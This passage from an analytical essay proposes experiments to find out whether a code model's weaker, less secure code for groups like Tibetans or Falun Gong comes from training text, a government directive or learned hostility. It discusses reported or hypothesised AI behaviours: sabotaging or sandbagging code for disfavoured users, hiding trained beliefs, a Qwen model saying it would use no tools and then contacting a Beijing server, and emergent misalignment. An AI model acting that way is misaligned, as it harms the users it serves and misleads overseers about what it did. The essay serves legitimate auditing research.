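A stronger check is to change the suspected documents, train a new model and measure the gap again. This needs no Hessian and doesn't assume that influences add. A researcher can also choose edits that distinguish between the explanations. The table continues the invented case, with 20,000 poor and 80,000 good documents in total, and gives the error rate that a model imitating quality would have when the cue is present.

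| Edit | What it changes | Errors with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 25.6% |
| Delete 800 poor files that don't mention the group | Slightly less poor code overall | 25.6% |
| Delete the 800 poor files that mention the group | Less poor code and fewer mentions | 10.6% |
| Replace the name in all 2,000 files | No mentions in code | 18% |
| Move the name from 400 poor files to 400 good ones | Only the mention ratio, from 2.7 to 1 | 18% |

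Moving the name is the most informative edit. If it closes the gap, scarcity can't be the reason. If hostile articles elsewhere in the corpus cause the gap, none of these edits to code should change it much, but deleting or rewriting the articles should. Deleting the poor files is easier, but the result is harder to interpret because those files might contain hostile comments. Matlin and colleagues point out more generally that a successful change to the data doesn't prove the explanation that motivated it.

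One retrained model can test many groups. The researcher could choose 40 groups with high mention ratios, move the names for a random 20 of them, and leave the other 20 as controls. The gap should shrink only for the edited groups.

Several runs are still necessary because a gap can vary with the random seed. If it varied by 2 percentage points from run to run, researchers would need about 16 runs with each version of the corpus to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point change for one group.

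By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. On a GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens would take about 420 hours, so 32 runs would take about 13,000 GPU-hours. Training a 7-billion-parameter model once on Olmo 3's whole training mix would take about 170,000 GPU-hours. Most university groups could run much smaller experiments. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that repeating all of theirs would take 730 GPU-hours.

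Continuing from a saved checkpoint takes less compute than starting again, and Lee and colleagues did this when they deleted whole types of text. After they deleted worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random deletions. But a checkpoint already contains what the model learned from earlier documents, so removing later ones may have little effect if the association with a group's name formed early.

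A small model may also be too weak to show the gap in its own code. The contrast in log-probabilities helps, because a model may prefer the safe version of a line before it can write the whole program. The result may still not hold for a large model. Coalson and colleagues chose tokens using the 160-million-parameter model, and the same choice reduced toxicity in models with up to 1 billion parameters, but all the models learned from the same text. Chen and colleagues applied their method to models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and found plausible training samples, but considered retraining at that scale too expensive.

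Training models of three or four sizes on the same edited corpus would show whether the effect shrinks with model size or grows, as the effect of buggy prompts did in Codex. Extending the trend to DeepSeek-R1 would still be a guess, because R1 is far larger and was trained on different data. Someone with enough hardware could use R1's public weights to compute its query gradient for a prompt about Tibet, then use that gradient to score documents from an open corpus. The scores would only estimate how training on those documents would change R1.

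## Telling a corpus effect from a deliberate directive

Outsiders can't edit R1's unreleased training data and retrain the model, but they can run it themselves. The explanations predict different effects on a gap when a researcher changes the model, the group, the wording or the task. The table compares three explanations and leaves out scarcity, which shouldn't affect most generic tasks.

| Test | Co-occurrence | Directive | Inferred badness |
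|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Gap already present | No gap, unless the order covered pretraining data | Gap present only if hostile pretraining text caused it |
| Unrelated developers' models | Similar gap if they learned from similar text | Gap only under the same authority | Gap wherever training was hostile to the group |
| Groups affected | Any with poor surrounding text, even neutral ones | Those the authority disfavours | Those the training portrays as bad |
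| Rising mention ratio | Errors rise smoothly | No effect; being on the list decides | No direct effect; hostility may act abruptly |
| Paraphrase and translation | Gap depends on the documents that use each wording | Gap survives, unless the order relied on keywords | Gap mostly survives and follows hostility |
| Kind of error | Amateur mistakes of many kinds | Exploitable flaws in working code | Harmful or half-hearted work, also outside code |
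| Refusals | None | Possible, but they would expose a secret order | Likely |
| Request for expert work | Gap shrinks | Gap remains | Gap mostly remains |

### The base model and the finished one

A gap that already exists in the base model can't have started in post-training. To look for one, a researcher can put the group cue in a comment at the top of a code file, add a function's name and description, and have both the base model and the finished model write the function. This works better than sending CrowdStrike's prompts to the base model, which may continue an instruction with more instructions. The finished model should also get the usual chat prompt, to check whether its gap appears in both formats.

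Odds are more useful than percentages for this comparison. In the idealised setting that Korbak and colleagues analysed, post-training leaves the odds ratio between prompts with and without the group cue unchanged if the reward does not depend on who the code is for. Any change in that ratio therefore measures how differently post-training treated the group.

In the first section's invented example, the base model errs in 18% of cases without the cue and 26% with it, an odds ratio of 1.6. Suppose the finished model's error rates are 2.1% and 8%. The gap has fallen from 8 percentage points to 6, but the odds ratio has risen to about 4. Post-training has therefore made the group worse off in relative terms, multiplying the odds ratio by about 2.5.

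A gap that grows during post-training doesn't have to come from hostility, because post-training can make a model more sensitive to irrelevant cues. The researcher should measure the same change with invented place names and count only the extra growth for the real group. Finding no gap in the base model is also weak evidence if that model rarely solves the tasks or ignores file headers. For the result to be informative, the base model should at least write worse code after a buggy example than after a clean one.

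R1 is a good candidate for this test because DeepSeek has also released its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and R1-Zero, which it trained from the same base with reinforcement learning but without the supervised examples it used for R1. A gap in all three models would point to pretraining, while a gap only in R1 would point to the supervised examples or to the later training that R1-Zero also lacked. CrowdStrike's published results don't include DeepSeek-V3-Base or R1-Zero.

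### Reading the aims of finetuning from output probabilities

A researcher can also compare the two models without knowing which behaviour to look for. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, have both models read the same ordinary web text and compare their *logits*, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. For a token v after the text x, the change is

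Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ_finetuned(x) − ℓᵛ_base(x)

At each position, the method picks the tokens whose scores rose most, then finds the tokens it picked most often. The recommended settings are 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions of each, and the top 100 tokens per position. The idea is that a model finetuned on cake baking will give "cake" a higher score even in text about something else.

In one test, the researchers applied the method to a version of Llama 3.3 70B that others had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The method found tokens, such as "Kotlin" and "chocolate", related to at least a third of the beliefs. The tokens it found depended on the text used. For example, Spanish and multilingual text produced colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

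If "Falun" or "Tibet" ranked high in a comparison of R1 with its base model, DeepSeek's post-training probably covered these subjects. That wouldn't show that the post-training made any code worse, because training a model to refuse requests or repeat official statements could raise the same words in the ranking. The political examples might also be too few to show up. Kocher and colleagues diluted the finetuning data they were trying to detect with at most twice as much ordinary pretraining text, whereas R1's post-training covered many subjects.

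Their method can be adapted to the quality gap by comparing the change with and without the group cue c:

[log p_R1(v | x, c) − log p_base(v | x, c)] − [log p_R1(v | x) − log p_base(v | x)]

Here x is a program up to the point where a safe and an unsafe version diverge, and v is the first token of the unsafe version. A positive value means post-training made this flaw relatively more likely for the group. The formula uses log-probabilities because a single logit has no fixed scale across contexts.

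### When there is no base model to compare

Both calculations need output scores from two models, and the token-by-token comparison also needs the models to share a tokenizer. Kocher and colleagues suggest that a technique for matching logits across tokenizers could remove the need for a shared tokenizer and allow comparisons with another developer's base model. But such a comparison would mix the effects of post-training with differences in the pretraining data.

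Another option is to edit the finished model. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*, reports that the AI security company Hirundo did this to Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. Apps the original model wrote for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those it wrote for a Chinese one. The Russian article *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026) gives the rates as 70% and 59%. After Hirundo removed what it calls the model's "CCP alignment" from the weights, the gap disappeared. On ten other coding tasks, the edited model built working apps as often as the original.

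If the result holds up, it counts against the co-occurrence explanation for this model, since removing a political attitude shouldn't improve code that imitates amateurs. But the edit can't show whether the attitude came from hostile pretraining text, political post-training or a deliberate directive. Almost any further adjustment might also have shrunk the gap, and an equally large edit unrelated to politics would test that. Hirundo markets such repairs, so an independent replication would be valuable. At these rates, an 11-point difference needs about 140 apps per customer to be statistically significant.

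Comparing successive releases can also help. The American national-security site Lawfare reports evidence that DeepSeek's models increasingly follow China's content rules. If political training causes the gap, the gap should tend to grow in releases that follow these rules more closely, at least among those built on the same base model.

### Which models and which groups

Developers in different countries may use much of the same web text, but a government can give orders only to developers within its reach. If American models also wrote worse code for Tibet, a Chinese directive would be an unlikely cause. Agreement among Chinese models is less informative because their developers share both a government and much of the Chinese-language web. A model trained on another model's outputs isn't independent evidence either.

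Among the four Chinese models that Booz Allen tested, vulnerability scores ranged from unchanged to 130% higher when the code was for a US federal agency. These differences are mild evidence against both a single order that all four developers followed equally and an effect of shared web text. Some of the variation may be chance, since so few runs were scored.

If a directive causes the worse answers, the affected groups should match the authority's list of opponents. Booz Allen describes such a list for China, the "Five Poisons": Falun Gong, Uyghurs, Tibetan separatism, Taiwan independence and Chinese democracy advocates. Testing only these groups can't distinguish the two explanations, because some of them may also appear near poor code and hostile text in the training data. The test also needs politically neutral groups whose names appear near poor code, perhaps Minecraft players, and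 groups that many people criticise but aren't on the list. A Slashdot commenter wondered how well a Western model would write code for Scientology, which would be a good counterpart to testing R1 on Falun Gong.

With enough groups, a researcher could estimate the three influences together:

log odds ratio(g) = α + β₁ · listed(g) + β₂ · log[mention ratio(g)] + β₃ · hostility(g)

Here "listed" is 1 for groups on the list and 0 for others, and hostility is the share of hostile documents among those that mention the group. A clearly positive β₁ would support a directive, a clearly positive β₂ would support co-occurrence, and a clearly positive β₃ would support inferred badness. But if post-training was hostile to exactly the groups on the list, β₁ would also include the effect of inferred badness.

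### A gradual effect or a switch

The hidden-quality formula predicts that errors rise gradually with the mention ratio. Under a directive, a listed group should have a gap even at a ratio of 1, and an unlisted group shouldn't have one even at a ratio of 4.

An average over many tasks can change smoothly even when behavior on individual tasks changes abruptly. Dubiński and colleagues found this when they varied the share of insecure code in finetuning data. With a code-like prompt, the overall rate of misaligned answers rose steadily with that share, but on individual questions misalignment sometimes appeared abruptly beyond a threshold, or peaked and then fell. To check this, they trained six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals for the peak and trough didn't overlap. A smooth average is therefore only weak support for co-occurrence, and researchers should also look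 at each task separately. A jump on most tasks that coincided with the list would be much harder to explain by co-occurrence.

### Other words for the same group

An association learned from a corpus depends partly on the particular words used. The Chinese government now prefers "Xizang" to "Tibet" in English, so the two names appear in different documents. Falun Gong's followers often call it "Falun Dafa", and the Chinese names for all these groups appear in yet other documents. If the co-occurrence explanation is right, the gap should vary with each name's mention ratio, unless the model treats the names as equivalent.

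A developer who wanted to disadvantage a group would probably train the model on many wordings and languages, but a crude directive might rely on a few keywords. If the model has inferred that the group is bad, the gap should persist through most rewording and be largest with words that appear in hostile text. Saxena found that rewording roughly halved the effect even of a deliberately planted trigger, so a somewhat smaller gap after a paraphrase fits all three explanations. A gap that reversed in another language would be more informative, because neither a directive nor general hostility predicts that. Booz Allen ran its prompts in English and Mandarin, but its published findings cover only the English ones.

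### Amateur mistakes and planted flaws

A single flaw rarely reveals its cause, because a beginner and a saboteur can both leave out the same check. A combination of flaws is better evidence. As an invented example, suppose a program can have two flaws, each of which appears independently in 50% of poor documents and 10% of good ones. Suppose also that a cue about the user's group raises the chance that a model imitates a poor document from 20% to 40%. Each flaw would then appear in 18% of the model's programs without the cue and 26% with it. If someone had instead trained the model to plant only the first flaw for this group, the second would stay at 18%.

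The researcher can extend this to signs of amateur work that wouldn't help an attacker, such as confusing variable names, duplicated code and programs that don't run. If the model is imitating amateur code, all of these should become more common, whereas a saboteur has reason to avoid them because broken code attracts attention.

It is harder to tell from the code whether a model has inferred that a group is bad, because such a model might plant serious flaws or just put in less effort. It should also give the group worse medical advice or translations. The co-occurrence explanation predicts this only where the documents that mention the group on those subjects are poor too.

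Booz Allen emphasises that standard security scanners missed many of the flaws in the Chinese models' code. That isn't a sign of sabotage by itself, because scanners often fail to detect a missing permission check, which is a common beginner's mistake.

### Refusals and requests for expert work

Co-occurrence with amateur code in the training data could explain why a model writes flawed code for a group, but it doesn't predict refusals. A model that regards a group as bad may well refuse to help it. A government could openly order refusals, but refusals would be counterproductive if it wanted to pass flawed code to an opponent unnoticed.

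Booz Allen tested whether refusals depend on the country involved by asking for matching tools, such as a detector for Chinese state hackers and one for Russian state hackers. It says every Chinese model refused the Chinese version and wrote the Russian one "in all cases". This can't be literally true, because its own chart shows no model refusing more than 80% of the China-related tasks on average. A weaker version of the claim would still be good evidence that the models treat criticism of China differently, but it wouldn't show that they write worse code when they comply.

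Asking the model for expert work should reduce a gap that comes from imitation. In the invented example, if the request cuts the odds of low quality to a fifth, the error rates fall from 18% and 26% to 12% and 15%, and the odds ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.3. A request that cut the odds of error by the same factor for both groups would leave the ratio at 1.6.

Luria reports that asking Qwen3-Coder for secure code didn't help, because the US contractor's apps were still 27% more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's. But the 19% figure, measured without this request, compares the US contractor with a Chinese one, so the two figures don't show whether the request changed the gap. A proper test would compare the same two customers with and without the request.

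### Reasoning traces as evidence

Reasoning traces can show that a model recognised the group, but they don't reliably show what determines its output. Booz Allen rates them more highly, calling them the most direct evidence of how training policy affects a model's output. One DeepSeek V4-Pro trace includes the fact that Falun Gong is banned in China, followed by a decision to decline. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, R1's trace includes a remark that helping Falun Gong "might be against policies", then a decision to focus on the technical aspects and a plan for the program. R1 often refused even after producing such a plan.

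The Indian Express's *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* describes a similar mismatch. In a security test by the Canadian AI company Cohere, the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next wrote that it would use no external tools, then tried to send a test string to a server in Beijing. Outside researchers suggested that the model had learned this behavior from practice tasks that stored files on Alibaba's cloud. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said it was "really hard to assign intention or motivation".

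In Booz Allen's most striking example, MiniMax M2.5's trace quoted a rule against military assistance, but the model still wrote the requested air-defence code. The code contained six "phantom imports", presumably references to software libraries that don't exist. Booz Allen interprets this as a policy that quietly degraded the code. But air-defence software may be harder to write than the baseline programs, and references to missing libraries would stop a program from running, which doesn't fit well with quiet degradation. The rule also covers military work in general and doesn't mention any group.

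Researchers can learn more from traces by editing them. They could put R1's reasoning for a neutral client after the Tibet prompt, let the model write its answer, and then do the reverse. If the flaws appear with the Tibet reasoning even under the neutral prompt, that suggests the group cue affects the code through the written reasoning. If they appear with the Tibet prompt even after neutral reasoning, the cue acts mainly in some other way. Researchers could also delete sentences about the group from the trace and check whether the code improves.

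A model might write "I will leave out the password check because they are separatists." If that reasoning affected the code, it would show that the model acted on a view of the group. It wouldn't prove a directive, because a model can't observe who chose its training data or why. The absence of such a sentence is only weak evidence that the model is imitating its training data.

### DeepSeek-R1, supposing the gap is real

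CrowdStrike's headline difference is statistically fragile, and Kroiz and Singh couldn't reproduce the effect, so there may be nothing to explain. If R1's gap is real, Taiwan and Hong Kong are the most useful cases for distinguishing a corpus effect from a directive. Both have many professional programmers, so the code around their names is unlikely to be unusually poor. The Washington Post reported, in a passage excerpted by Slashdot, that code for Taiwan was also "somewhat more apt" to be of low quality. CrowdStrike tested both but published no rates for them, and named neither among its examples of triggers with significant effects.

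A clear gap for Taiwan would count against the co-occurrence explanation, provided a corpus measurement confirmed a mention ratio near 1. If Tibet had a gap but Taiwan and Hong Kong didn't, poor surrounding code would become a more plausible explanation. However, a directive might apply to independence campaigners but not to ordinary Taiwanese companies, so the test should include a Taiwanese chip manufacturer, a Taiwan independence group and, as a control, an independence group elsewhere, such as Scotland.

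The refusals for Falun Gong came from R1's own weights, so they are good evidence that DeepSeek's training treated the group specially, perhaps only through a rule about organisations banned in China. They aren't evidence that the training made R1's code for the group worse, but they suggest a further test. If the trained tendency to refuse also lowers the quality of the code R1 does write for the group, that code should be worst on the tasks R1 refuses most often.

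The distilled model built on Llama had much the same bias, but it learned from R1's responses and could have picked up the bias there, whether R1's own bias came from its corpus, an order or inferred badness. The result therefore doesn't show that the bias comes from web text shared by Chinese and American models. To test that, the distilled model must be compared with the plain Llama model that DeepSeek started from. If plain Llama has the same bias, neither DeepSeek's post-training nor an order to DeepSeek is needed to explain it. If it doesn't, the distilled model probably got the bias from R1's responses, and what caused it in R1 is still unknown.

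CrowdStrike may already have the answer. One of its two published comparison models is an open Western model with 70 billion parameters and no reasoning stage. That description would fit plain Llama, but the company doesn't name the model and reports only its error rate on prompts without triggers.

### The case for each explanation

The main evidence for co-occurrence is the kind of mistakes R1 made. Its payment code for the Tibetan financial institution was insecure and invalid, yet R1 described it as following "PayPal's best practices". This looks more like overconfident incompetence than careful sabotage. But it is only one example, and R1 also makes mistakes when the prompt mentions no group. Tibet is also probably rare in code, so the co-occurrence explanation would require the model to transfer an association from prose.

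Supporters of the directive explanation can point out that the Chinese government has a known list of opponents and legal power over developers, and that models already refuse to help some of these groups. Secret sabotage is also hard to detect. In an exercise described by Kocher and colleagues, auditors looking for two deliberately underperforming models among five classified only one of the five correctly. But the difficulty of detecting sabotage isn't evidence that it happened. R1's frequent refusals would have alerted Falun Gong, and raising the error rate by a few percentage points would be an unreliable way to harm the group. The highest published error rate was for the Islamic State, which Western models also refuse to help, so an order aimed only at Beijing's political opponents wouldn't explain the whole pattern.

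Inferred badness explains more of the reported pattern than the other two. It can explain why R1 refuses some groups, writes worse code for them when it complies, and does worst for a terrorist organisation. Dubiński and colleagues also produced conditional misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, a later model from the same company, by mixing insecure code or bad security advice with ordinary data. But their model learned from examples of bad work, whereas political training presumably consists of refusals and official statements. None of these studies shows that learning to criticise a group makes a model write worse code for it. Running the hostile-prose arm of the four-arm experiment as finetuning could test this.

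### Mixed causes

Several causes can contribute to the same gap. In the earlier example, the base model had an odds ratio of 1.6 and the finished model had one of 4, so both the corpus and post-training contributed. On a logarithmic scale, the corpus accounts for about a third of the gap and post-training for the rest. But this division doesn't show how large a gap either would have produced alone. Post-training may only strengthen an association that already exists, in which case a cleaner corpus would prevent the whole gap.

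A researcher could measure the effects of both causes by training four small models: one with poor code around a group's name in its pretraining data, one with political post-training, one with both, and one with neither. Suppose each cause alone produces a gap of 3 percentage points and the two together produce a gap of 12. Then 6 of the 12 points come from the interaction between them, and removing either cause would shrink the gap by 9 points.

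A developer can also carry out a directive through the selection of pretraining data. Booz Allen says that Chinese law requires training data, as well as models, to reflect "Core Socialist Values". If a developer removed good documents about a group to comply, the base model would have the gap, its errors would look amateur, and a request for expert work would reduce them. Most rows of the table would then point to co-occurrence, which would correctly describe how the model learned the gap.

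The order would still leave a trace in the corpus. Let k be the share of documents that the developer keeps. Then

mention ratio after selection = ratio before × [k(poor, g) / k(poor)] ÷ [k(good, g) / k(good)]

Suppose the ratio on the open web is 1, and the developer keeps 30% of good documents that mention the group and 80% of all other documents. The ratio rises to 2.7, the same as in the invented example. An auditor with access to the corpus could compare it with a web crawl from the same period and check whether good documents are missing more often when they name the group.

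A filter not designed to disadvantage the group could leave the same pattern if it misidentified local names as another language or removed whole websites because of their politics. Censoring political websites would not count as a directive under this definition unless the aim was to give the group worse help. That aim would be more plausible if ordinary code files had disappeared along with the political articles, but only instructions, filter lists or testimony from the people involved could establish it.
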